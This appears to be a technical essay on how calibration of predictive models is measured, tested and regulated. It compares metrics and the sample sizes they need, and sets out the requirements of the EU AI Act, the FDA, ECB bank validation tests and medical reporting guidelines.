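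Clustering also makes bins mostly unnecessary, an advantage that Dai and Wang don't mention. When a model uses only 23 different numbers, the approver can check its accuracy at each common number directly. GPT-5.2 replied "95" about 408 times, which is enough to estimate its accuracy at that number to within about three percentage points. The scaling-binning calibrator is designed to limit the number of distinct outputs for the same reason. Only the rare replies need pooling, and an approver can choose the groups before the test.

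The ranking of the six models was much more stable than the ECE of any one of them. Averaged over the three question sets, ECE ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5.2 to 0.17 for the smaller of two Qwen3 models. Dai and Wang also measured discrimination, which is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. Discrimination is a different property from calibration, but with ECE differences of this size, it gave the same ranking, apart from two models that tied on ECE. The order by ECE was also the same on each of the three question sets, except for those two.

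### When accuracy enters the score

That agreement doesn't always hold. The largest disagreements in these experiments are between calibration metrics and proper scores. Kalampalikis and colleagues report both for CIFAR-100:

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE, 10 bins | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.0% | 0.266 | 0.60 | 2.98 |
| Joint training | 70.5% | 0.080 | 0.41 | 1.08 |
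| Variational two-stage training | 52.7% | 0.023 | 0.61 | 1.81 |

Variational two-stage training retrains the last layers of the network and averages the predictions from several random versions of them. It has by far the lowest ECE of the three methods and is the only one that would pass an approval limit of 0.05. But it misclassifies almost half of the images, and its Brier score is no better than that of the badly overconfident network from ordinary training. Joint training has more than three times its ECE but is better on every other measure in the table. Changing the bins would not reveal this problem, because the variational network's confidence matches its accuracy fairly well.

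On SVHN, joint training with label smoothing does better than ordinary training on accuracy (96.3% against 95.8%) and log loss (0.21 against 0.32), but worse on ECE (0.074 against 0.033). The likely cause is underconfidence, since label smoothing pulls confidence towards 0.91 while the network is right 96% of the time. ECE penalises underconfidence as much as overconfidence of the same size. Log loss penalises confident mistakes especially heavily, and the ordinarily trained network makes more of them.

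An approver needs to respond to these two cases differently. Recalibration can often fix an underconfident network without changing any of its answers, but it can't fix a network that is wrong on 47% of the images, because that network needs better answers.

Some recalibration methods change a model's answers, sometimes for the worse. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, studied networks that label every pixel of an image, such as those that outline brain tumours on scans. Developers usually fit the recalibration on a small set of held-out images, and it can change which label ranks first for some pixels. In one of the paper's examples, this moved the boundary of a tumour. A hospital that compared only calibration errors before and after recalibration could therefore approve a version that outlines tumours less accurately. Temperature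 scaling avoids this because it never changes the order of the labels. Kirscher and colleagues also built more flexible methods that never change the first-ranked label, and found that these still calibrated well.

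## How much data a pass or fail verdict needs

Even when the model, metric and bins are fixed, the verdict can depend on the number of test cases. Chance alone gives even a perfectly calibrated model a positive binned ECE, and this error is larger on smaller tests.

### The null reading of binned ECE

Suppose n patients fall into m bins of equal size. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome given the prediction, which is 0.4 for a risk of 20% or 80%. Each bin holds n/m patients, so chance moves its frequency by about $\sigma\sqrt{m/n}$. The average size of a normally distributed deviation is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so

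$$\text{null reading}\;\approx\;0.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}.$$

With 15 bins and an outcome standard deviation (σ) of 0.4 within each bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an average measured expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.039 on 1,000 patients and 0.012 on 10,000. If the approval limit is 0.03, that model fails nearly nine times in ten when tested on 1,000 patients and almost never when tested on 10,000.

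Published results can be as low as the null reading. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) highlights an ECE of 0.012 that Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 for an image classifier on CIFAR-100 after temperature scaling. The formula gives about the same null reading for 10,000 images, 15 bins and σ = 0.4. The result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but small errors could easily have gone undetected.

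The null reading also depends on the model. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper on training networks to infer the settings of scientific simulators, points out that the spread of a model's predictions across the bins determines the amount of noise. A model for a disease with a 2% risk has a σ of only 0.14, so its null reading on 1,000 patients is about 0.014.

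Adding bins as the sample grows can cancel the benefit of more data. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove that if the number of cases per bin stays bounded while the bins get narrower, the null reading never goes to zero. They recommend metrics based on running totals instead. One of these is the sample version of the cutoff error, which needs no bins and has a null reading of about $1.6\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, or 0.020 for 1,000 patients and 0.006 for 10,000.

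### Dividing by the null reading

One way to allow for noise is to divide ECE by its null reading, the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence scores would get. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It keeps each model's confidence scores, randomly labels each answer right or wrong using its score as the probability of being right, and averages the recalculated ECE over 200 draws. A perfectly calibrated model has a ratio of 1 on average and can reach about 1.5 by chance. Almost every combination of model and question tested had an ECE above its null reading, often several times higher.

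The ratio measures the strength of the evidence, though, and not the size of the error. Take a model that overstates everyone's risk by two percentage points, again with 15 equal-count bins and σ = 0.4:

| Test patients | Null reading | Expected binned ECE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.042 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 5.1 |

The model is equally miscalibrated in every row, but with a limit of 1.5 on the ratio, it would usually pass on the smallest test and fail on the largest. Sharma and colleagues compare models on identical items, which removes the effect of sample size. But a more confident model has a smaller null reading, so it can have a higher ratio than a less confident model with the same ECE.

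### Evidence of error and evidence of safety

A regulator could ask a developer whether there is evidence that the model is miscalibrated, or whether there is evidence that its error is below a limit t. The first question puts the burden of proof on the regulator, and the second puts it on the developer.

For the first question, the null hypothesis is that the model is perfectly calibrated, and the model passes unless the data contradict this. For the second, the null hypothesis is that the error is at least t, and the model passes only if the data rule this out, meaning that an upper confidence bound on the error is below t.

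The simplest possible check shows the difference. Compare the average prediction with the overall frequency of disease, at the usual 5% significance level, with σ = 0.4 and t = 0.02. The table gives the chance of passing:

| True average error | Rule for passing | 100 patients | 1,000 patients | 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant error | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | Upper bound below 0.02 | 0% | 0% | over 99% |
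| 0.01 | No significant error | 94% | 88% | 29% |
| 0.01 | Upper bound below 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.05 | No significant error | 76% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.05 | Upper bound below 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first rule favors small test sets. A model that is off by five points has a 76% chance of passing with 100 patients and almost no chance with 1,000, while a model with an acceptable error of 0.01 usually fails with 10,000. Under the second rule, no model passes with 1,000 patients because the allowance for chance (0.021) is larger than the limit, so a developer with a good model has a reason to collect more data.

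Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, construct an interval for the root-mean-square version of ECE. They suggest that if the interval touches zero, the provider can argue that the model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the given test data. But with a small enough test set, almost any interval will touch zero. An approver should look at the upper end of the interval, which shows how large the calibration error could plausibly be.

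Statisticians have long known that a large enough sample can make a trivial error statistically significant. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) studies forecasts of quantities such as temperature or a robot's position, and checks whether a 95% interval contains the outcome 95% of the time. If the true spread of the outcomes is 0.1% wider than forecast, the test statistic grows in proportion to the square root of the sample size. By Valentin's formula, it becomes significant at about two million cases, although such an error is too small to matter in practice.

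Valentin's remedy is a tolerance, typically 0.01 to 0.05, that an engineer sets in advance. But his rule adds the allowance for chance to the tolerance, so small tests are still easier to pass. With a tolerance of 0.02, intervals can pass a test of 100 cases with coverage up to 14 percentage points too low, and a test of 10,000 with coverage up to 3.2 points too low. He calls this an equivalence test, but an equivalence test is normally designed to treat the deviation as too large until the data show otherwise. That requires subtracting the allowance from the tolerance, which leaves 0.8 points at 10,000 cases and makes a test of 100 cases impossible to pass.

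He also proposes one-sided tests that reject overconfident forecasts and accept cautious ones. These tests suit a robot near a cliff, which loses little by staying farther from the edge, but they are less suitable for a disease model, where overstating the risk leads to unnecessary treatment.

### Tests for perfect calibration

Several good tests exist for the first question, and they are useful for catching bad models even though passing them proves little.

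The most flexible method is the resampling that Sharma and colleagues use for the null reading, because it works for any metric. The approver simulates many sets of outcomes from the model's own probabilities, scores the model on each, and rejects it if its real score is higher than 95% of the simulated ones. The bootstrap instead redraws real patients from the test set to put error bars on a score. Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contain the true value less often than they should, especially when the calibration error is small, as it would be in most approval decisions.

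Testing each bin separately is a common mistake. Valentin calculates that ten independent tests at the 5% level would reject a perfectly calibrated model about 40% of the time.

Chatterjee and Barber turn rankECE into a test that needs no bins or simulations. For a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are independent and average zero, so rankECE does too. The test rejects the model if

$$\frac{\sqrt n\;\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}}}{\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i Z_i^2(1-Z_i)^2}}\;>\;1.645 .$$

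With 2,000 scans and predictions of 20% or 80%, the cutoff for rankECE is 0.0059. Since rankECE is in squared units, this corresponds to a typical gap of nearly 8 percentage points. The formula for this cutoff relies on a large-sample approximation. A second version of the formula is valid for any sample of at least four cases, but it gives a cutoff of 0.015 here, or a gap of 12 points.

Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*, instead leave a gap between the two hypotheses. Their tester must accept a perfectly calibrated model and reject one whose lower distance from calibration is at least ε, each with probability at least 2/3. It may give either answer for models in between. The approver can make it as reliable as they want by running it on enough independent samples and taking the majority verdict. They prove that the number of cases needed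 grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$, and that no method can improve on this rate. For versions based on smoothed or interval forms of ECE, the number grows like $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$, which at ε = 0.02 is about seven times as many cases, ignoring constants.

Their tolerant version is closer to what an approver needs. It accepts every model whose distance from calibration is at most $\varepsilon_2$ and rejects every model whose distance is at least $\varepsilon_1$. If the tester uses smCE, $\varepsilon_1$ must be at least four times $\varepsilon_2$, because smCE can be anywhere from half to double the distance. A slower algorithm avoids this restriction by approximating the lower distance directly.

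Hartline and colleagues obtain the same detection rate with the averaged two-bin error (ATB), which can be computed in time proportional to n. ATB's null reading is the variance term in its formula, which is 0.00016 for σ = 0.4 and 1,000 patients. Their theorem doesn't give a ready-made cutoff, but the approver can find one by resampling.

### A sample size for a limit of 0.02

For the second question, the approver needs a bound on how far a measured error can be from the true one. Rossellini and colleagues prove one for the cutoff error that holds for every population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured and true values differ by at most

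$$\frac{20+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

For δ = 0.05, this margin is $22.4/\sqrt n$. On 2,000 scans it is 0.50, which is useless. Bringing it down to 0.02 takes

$$n=\Big(\frac{22.4}{0.02}\Big)^2\approx 1.26\text{ million cases.}$$

Even then, a model could pass a limit of 0.02 only if its measured error were exactly zero, and a perfectly calibrated model still shows some error on a finite sample. Allowing for that nonzero error raises the requirement to about 1.3 million examples. A model with a measured error of 0.01 would need about 5 million.

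The required sample is this large mostly because the constant 20 has to cover the worst case. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues show that for a calibrated model on a large sample, the measured cutoff error behaves like $\sigma/\sqrt n$ times the range of a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. That range exceeds 2.5 only 5% of the time. With σ = 0.4, the margin is about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.02 for 2,500 cases and 0.01 for 10,000. This is an approximation for nearly calibrated models, not a guarantee, but it cuts the sample size by a factor of about 500. A hospital could reasonably plan its test with the approximation, but a regulator who wants a proof that covers every possible model needs the larger constant.

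The table compares the number of cases needed to measure different errors to within 0.02 with 95% confidence:

| Metric | Basis | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Normal approximation | 1,500 |
| Cutoff error | Brownian approximation | 2,500 |
| Cutoff error | Proven for every population | 1.26 million |
| rankECE, in its own squared units | Proven for every population | 23,000 |
| rankECE, to within 0.02² | Proven for every population | 58 million |
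| Exact ECE, after adding noise to the model | Proven bound, tested on synthetic data | About 10 million |
| Exact ECE of an arbitrary model | | No number is enough |

RankECE appears to need little data only because its units are squared. An error of 0.02 on that scale corresponds to a typical gap of 0.14, so the requirement in the fourth row is much looser than the one in the third.

The figure for exact ECE comes from Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*. They get around the impossibility of estimating exact ECE by randomly perturbing each prediction, on a scale of about 0.016. This guarantees that the true frequency varies smoothly with the perturbed prediction, whatever the original model. On three classification tasks, noise of this size had almost no effect on how well the model separated the two classes. The certificate covers only the perturbed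 model, so the hospital would have to use the noisy predictions. In theory the margin shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

A developer who can't add noise may instead assume that the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises. Ciosek and colleagues also give a bound for that case, but it shrinks even more slowly. They also tested ordinary binned ECE on four synthetic models. It was very accurate on three, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they used.

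Wang looks at how the requirement changes as models improve. If a model is wrong on a share ε of the questions and its calibration gap changes at most L times as fast as its confidence, the smallest error that n questions can reveal is of the order of

$$\Big(\frac{L\varepsilon}{n}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

With L = 1, the floor is 0.022 for the 14,042 questions of MMLU, 0.079 for the 817 of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.136 for the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. These figures are rough guides because the theorem gives the rate but not the constant. Better models have lower floors, but the floor falls more slowly than the error rate, so measuring calibration to within a fixed fraction of the error rate takes more data as models improve.

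Wang also estimates that checking calibration to within 0.02 for ten demographic groups, the smallest with 5% of the population, would take 1.25 million labelled cases under illustrative settings for the EU's AI Act. This seems ten times too high, because the paper's formula gives 125,000 cases for the smallest group, and the same cases can be used to check all ten.

Testing a model's calibration requires labelled data. Wang notes that a calibrated model and a miscalibrated one can produce identical predictions, so no method that looks only at the model's outputs can tell them apart, including having another language model judge the answers without a reference. An auditor can get by with fewer labels by choosing which cases to label. When Wang concentrated the labelling on the most informative confidence levels, 2,000 labelled MMLU questions were enough to estimate the calibration error of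 three language models to within about 0.009.

Comparing two models' calibration can take far fewer labelled questions than certifying either model. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use base language models to correct their overconfident instruction-tuned versions in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, and suggest using a small labelled set to check which of the two is better calibrated. If one model's average overconfidence is 0.02 and the other's is 0.12, about 130 questions put the difference two standard errors from zero, assuming the models make their mistakes independently. The same 130 questions would be too few to show that the better model's error is below 0.05.

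### Why a limit doesn't carry over

A limit of 0.02 means something different for each metric. The second column of the table gives the amount by which a model could overstate everyone's risk before it reaches the limit, and the third gives the reading for model A from the two hospital models:

| Metric | Overstatement that reaches 0.02 | Model A | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0.02 | 0.49 | Fail |
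| Cutoff error | 0.02 | 0.245 | Fail |
| SmoothECE | 0.02 | 0.062 | Fail |
| smCE | 0.02 | 0.0049 | Pass |
| rankECE | 0.14 | 0.24 | Fail |
| ATB (predictions spread evenly) | 0.17 | 0.0024 | Pass |

The first four metrics agree when a model's errors are all in the same direction, but their limits aren't interchangeable. Exact ECE is the strictest of the four, and model A passes on smCE while failing on the other three. An inequality proved by Rossellini and colleagues guarantees only that dCE is below 0.42 when cutoff error is below 0.02.

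A limit on dCE can be converted into a limit on exact ECE if the model can output only certain values. Rossellini and colleagues show that when different predictions are at least b apart, exact ECE is at most (1 + 1/b) times dCE. For a model that rounds to tenths, the factor is 11, so a dCE below 0.0018 guarantees an exact ECE below 0.02. For one that rounds to whole percentages, the factor is 101, and dCE would have to be below 0.0002 for the same guarantee.

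With binned ECE, the limit also depends on the choice of bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues consider this arbitrary choice especially troublesome for regulators who want a universal standard.

A limit also does not carry over from common diseases to rare ones. If 1.5% of patients have a disease, a program that gives every patient a risk of zero has an exact ECE, smCE, dCE and cutoff error of 0.015. It passes a limit of 0.02 on all four metrics even though it misses every case.

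## What regulators, standards and developers now ask for

The EU AI Act does not specify a calibration metric or limit calibration error. The European Central Bank asks lenders for a calibration test, but its instructions for default probabilities set no passing threshold. Medical guidance recommends a calibration curve over a single number. A hospital that wants a threshold such as "exact ECE below 0.02" must therefore set its own.

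### Accuracy in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

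Article 15 doesn't mention calibration, define accuracy or give any figure, so a provider could declare only the share of correct answers. That share can mislead when a model outputs probabilities, because it depends on the cutoff. For example, model A gets every scan right at a cutoff of 0.5 but misses every diseased one at 0.6.

Article 13 is a better basis for requiring calibration evidence. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must include, "where applicable", information that helps deployers (organisations that use the system, such as hospitals) interpret the output and use it appropriately. A hospital can't interpret a predicted probability without knowing how well calibrated the model is. But the wording allows a provider to say that the score is only a ranking and shouldn't be treated as a probability.

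The same article requires providers to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. One example would be a change in how common the disease is, which can worsen a model's calibration without changing how it ranks patients. "When appropriate", providers must also report the system's performance for specific groups of people.

Neither article covers bins, sample size or gaming. The provider chooses the metric and the test, and for most stand-alone high-risk systems the Act also lets the provider assess its own compliance. The provider of model B could truthfully declare a binned ECE of 0, using 15 equal-width bins. Article 13 requires the instructions to be complete, correct and clear, so an authority could object to that figure, but it would have to find its own grounds for preferring another metric.

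These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the first amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

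### The unwritten accuracy standard

European technical standards could supply the missing detail. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards, and the European Commission reviews them. If the Commission then publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following it meets the corresponding legal requirements, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A calibration metric in such a standard would matter much more than one in a research paper, even though using the standard would remain voluntary.

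Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives having standards ready in time as one reason for the postponement. The accuracy standard is still far from finished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), published in July by Luxembourg's standards body, lists three parts of the planned "trustworthiness framework", on logging, transparency and human oversight. Accuracy is to be part 4. DIN's project page for *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the German project for that part, 16 months before the first deadline.

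A finished standard still has to pass the Commission's review. The vote on a standard for quality management closed in June 2026, but iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), lists it as not harmonised. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

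Hospitals that use image models may get an answer sooner from a separate DIN draft published in May 2026, *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems*. It covers quantitative metrics and includes requirements for implementing them. For binned ECE, such requirements would have to specify the number and type of bins.

International standards offer little help so far. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) has clauses on accuracy, precision, recall, ROC curves and many other measures, but none on calibration or the Brier score. The closest measure it covers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If an assessor uses it to compare each prediction with the outcome of that case, it is the log loss, a proper score. If the assessor uses it to compare the share of scans the model labels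 as diseased with the true share, model B gets a perfect result at a cutoff of 0.5, because it labels the right number of scans as diseased (half), even though all of those labels are wrong.

The 2022 document has clauses on significance tests and on corrections for running many tests at once, which an assessor would need when checking several bins separately. Its planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, is still a draft under review by ISO's members.

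In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that use the framework choose their own metrics. It doesn't prescribe risk tolerance, so it sets no limit for any calibration metric.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold in the US, including software that reads scans. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software (Federal Register, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, 2025). According to Chen's trade guide, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (2026), the draft covers the whole life of a device, from data management to what a developer should submit, and was still a draft in May 2026. The FDA has put the final version on its guidance agenda's B-list, for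 documents it will publish if resources permit.

Finishing the guidance wouldn't create a legal limit on calibration error, because developers may use methods other than those FDA guidance recommends. A limit for one device is more feasible, because a developer can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to the device so that the FDA can authorise them in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that such a plan includes performance requirements for the changes. A developer who expects to recalibrate a model every year could therefore include a calibration metric, a limit and a test procedure, and would be committed to all three before seeing the new data.

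### How European banks test default probabilities

Bank supervisors have much more experience with estimated probabilities. A bank that has permission to use its own credit models estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD) over the next year. The PD helps determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses, so a bank that underestimates its PDs holds too little.

The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) describe a common set of tests for these models. They aren't legally binding, but they explain how to comply with ECB decisions that require the reports. According to the ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024), significant banks must report validation results for all their approved internal models of credit, market and counterparty risk.

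The calibration test works on rating grades. The bank sorts its customers into grades at the start of the year and normally gives everyone in a grade the same PD. At the end of the year it counts the customers N and the defaults D in each grade. The *Jeffreys test* then asks how plausible it is that the grade's true default rate θ was no higher than the PD. It starts from a standard neutral assumption about θ and updates it with the year's defaults, which gives

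$$p=\Pr(\theta\le \mathrm{PD}),\qquad \theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}\big(D+\tfrac12,\;N-D+\tfrac12\big).$$

A value of p near zero means the bank has probably underestimated the risk. The bank reports p for every grade and for the whole portfolio.

Suppose a grade has a PD of 2%, but 3% of its customers default:

| Customers in the grade | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 0.22 |
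| 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 300 | Less than 0.000001 |

The estimate is equally wrong in every row, but the smallest grade gives almost no evidence of it. Like other tests that look for proof of error, this one is more likely to miss errors in small samples, and it flags trivial errors in very large ones. In a grade of a million customers with the same PD, a default rate of 2.04% would give a p of about 0.002.

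For very safe customers, p can also be misleadingly low. In a grade of 100 customers with a PD of 0.1%, one default gives a p of 0.022, although at least one default would occur in 9.5% of years if the PD were exactly right. A supervisor who failed every grade with p below 0.05 would fail this one almost twice as often as intended. The ECB acknowledges that small samples limit such tests and says it will allow for this when interpreting the results.

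The formula also treats defaults as independent, but a recession makes many borrowers default together. If good and bad years are equally common, with default rates of 1% and 3%, a PD of 2% is right on average. In a bad year, a grade of 1,000 customers would still produce the p of 0.016 in the table. So it makes sense that the ECB's instructions set no value of p below which a PD model automatically fails.

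### What follows a poor result

The ECB has the bank's internal validation staff give the model one of four overall ratings, from "no deficiencies" to "severe deficiencies", rather than setting a pass mark for p. The instructions tie the two worst ratings to the effect on the bank's *risk-weighted exposure amount*, the total from which its capital requirement is calculated. For example, an error that could change this total by at least 5% but less than 10% is a major deficiency, and one that could change it by 10% or more is a severe deficiency.

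These percentages are the closest any of these rules come to a numerical limit on miscalibration. They measure the error by its consequences for one specific use of the predictions, as the decision-based metrics also try to do. An underestimate of one fiftieth in a grade of a million customers could have a very small p-value and still fall well below the 5% mark.

A bank doesn't automatically have to stop using a model that gets a bad rating. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, supervisors review at least every three years whether banks still meet the conditions for using their own models. When a supervisor finds material deficiencies, it can order the bank to correct them or to hold extra capital in the meantime. A bank that no longer meets the conditions must normally present a plan for meeting them again, and can lose permission to use the model if the plan fails.

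### Why the bank test is hard to game

Rating grades avoid most of the problems with bins. When every customer in a grade has the same probability of default (PD), comparing that PD with the grade's default rate checks calibration exactly as defined. Some models instead give each customer a different PD. Banks that use these models map the PDs to a rating scale and report the average for each grade, so errors in opposite directions can cancel within a grade.

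A bank can still weaken the test by using many small grades. If 1,000 customers with 30 defaults form one grade with a PD of 2%, p is 0.016. If the same customers are split into ten grades of 100, with three defaults in each and the same PD, p is 0.22 for every grade. The portfolio-level test guards against this because it pools all the customers. It can't replace the grade-level tests because an overestimate in one grade can offset an underestimate in another.

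The bank sets its probabilities of default (PDs) at the start of the year, before the outcomes used to test them are known, so it can't recalibrate them on the test data. The one exception is when supervisors approved a material change to the model during the year. The bank may then run the tests on the new version instead, whose developers might have seen some of that year's defaults.

Putting everybody in one grade at the average default rate would do well on the Jeffreys test, as it does on most calibration metrics. Two other tests in the same report would expose it. One compares the model's current discrimination with its discrimination when the bank first validated it. The measure is the AUC, the chance that a customer who defaulted had a worse grade than one who didn't, with ties counting half. A single grade gives an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The other test uses an index of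 how concentrated customers are in a few grades:

$$HI=1+\frac{\log\big((CV^2+1)/K\big)}{\log K},\qquad CV^2=K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(R_i-\frac1K\Big)^2,$$

where K is the number of grades and $R_i$ is the share of customers in grade i. The index is 0 if customers are spread evenly and 1 if they are all in one grade.

Banks must also report how many customers they excluded because of outdated ratings and how many of those customers defaulted, which makes it harder to improve the figures by leaving out borrowers who default. For exclusions caused by faults in the rating process, they report only the number of customers. They also report how often staff overrode the model's rating.

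The Jeffreys test is one-sided, so it does not detect PDs that are too high. The tested PD also includes any safety margin the bank has added. A bank could therefore pass easily by exaggerating its risks, but this would normally raise its capital requirement. Validation staff can also rate a large overestimate as a deficiency, because the deficiency scale covers both overestimates and underestimates.

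### Curves, slopes and net benefit in medicine

Disease models aren't subject to capital requirements, which discourage banks from overestimating risk, so medical statisticians check for both overestimates and underestimates. They also prefer to see at which levels of predicted risk the errors occur.

They usually start with two numbers from a logistic regression of the outcome on the model's own prediction:

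$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(Y=1)=\alpha+\beta\,\operatorname{logit} f(X),$$

where the logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). For a calibrated model, the *calibration slope* β is 1 and the *calibration intercept* α is 0. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of a model that fits its training data too closely. To find the intercept, statisticians usually fix the slope at 1, so that a positive value means the model underestimates risk overall.

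The model that predicts 0.2 for half of its patients, 30% of whom have the disease, and correctly predicts 0.7 for the rest has a slope of 0.76 and an intercept of 0.27. The slope is below 1 because its predictions are too spread out, and the intercept is above 0 because they are too low on average. Its exact ECE of 0.05 doesn't show either problem.

The slope also distinguishes the two hospital models. Both sort the scans perfectly, so the regression pushes the slope towards infinity for model A and towards minus infinity for model B. A negative slope means that the outcome becomes less likely as the predicted probability rises. The constant prediction of 0.5 has no slope because it never varies.

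A miscalibrated model can have a calibration slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 if its predictions are alternately too high and too low along the scale, because the errors cancel in the regression. This is why Ben Van Calster and colleagues put a calibration plot, but not ECE, on their short list of essential results in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The plot usually shows observed frequency against prediction as a smooth curve, without bins. The analyst still has to choose the amount of smoothing, and too much hides alternating errors just as wide bins do.

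Van Calster and other medical statisticians have suggested at least 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for such a curve. If 2% of patients have the disease, the test needs about 10,000 people. If half have it, 400 are enough, but with that many even the average error can be measured only to within about four percentage points (for predictions of 20% or 80%). The suggested minimum is enough to see the rough shape of the curve but far too small to show that the error is below 0.02.

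The short list also includes the AUC, a plot of the predictions for patients with and without the disease, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as *net benefit*. For a clinician who treats at cutoff t, net benefit is

$$\mathrm{NB}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}.$$

The factor t/(1 − t) converts needless treatments into the same units as correct ones. At a cutoff of 10%, nine needless treatments cancel out one correct treatment. If clinicians treat at 0.5 or above, the net benefit is 0.5 for model A, −0.5 for model B and 0 for the constant prediction, which ranks the three correctly by a wide margin. Net benefit always ranks models in the same order as the clinician's loss used earlier, because that loss equals (1 − t) times the difference between the disease frequency and the net benefit. Different clinics treat at different risks,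 so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of cutoffs as a decision curve.

TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is the main guideline for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. Its 27-item checklist asks researchers to explain which performance measures, such as calibration, they used and why, and to give confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. It also asks them to justify their sample size and say where to find the study's protocol and registration. If the protocol specified the metric and the smoothing, readers can check whether the analysis changed after the results came in.

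TRIPOD+AI specifies what a paper should report, and a paper about a badly calibrated model can comply with every item. Neither TRIPOD+AI nor Van Calster and colleagues' list sets a pass mark.

### Published figures for language models

Developers of language models have published calibration figures too. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), for example, gives an ECE of 0.007 on part of MMLU before post-training, the stage that turns the model into an assistant, and 0.074 afterwards. Both figures use the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters A to D, counting all four options for each question.

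Counting every option makes the calibration error look smaller. Suppose a model answers four-option questions, gives its first choice a 90% probability, and is right 80% of the time. Its top-label error is 0.10. The other three options share 10% of the probability but contain the right answer 20% of the time, so their probabilities are too low by an average of about 0.033. The average gap over all four options is 0.05. An approver couldn't fairly compare GPT-4's 0.074, which counts every option, with a top-label ECE, even on the same questions.

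Users also can't infer much from those probabilities about the percentages a model states in conversation. Models must state such a percentage with each answer on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of about 2,500 expert-level questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. Its scoring program sorts the answers by confidence into groups of about 100 and reports the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy. With groups of that size, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is mostly between 50% and 80% would score four or five percentage points by chance alone. That hardly matters for a model that is off by 40 points, but it would make a limit of two points (0.02) meaningless.

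For newer models, outside researchers have published calibration figures based on stated percentages. Dai and Wang report binned ECE, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank models by Brier score, so their main results aren't comparable either.

### Adapting the bank test for approvals

An approver could turn the Jeffreys test into an approval test by asking whether the data show that the true frequency is below an agreed ceiling.

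Suppose a disease model puts some patients in a 10% risk band, and the hospital will tolerate a true frequency of up to 12%. In one test, 10 of 100 such patients have the disease, and in another, 100 of 1,000 do. The ECB's p is about 0.5 both times, which gives no reason for concern. But under the same beta distribution, the probability that the true frequency is below 12% is only 72% in the small test and 98% in the large one. If the hospital requires 95%, the small test isn't enough and the developer has to collect more data.

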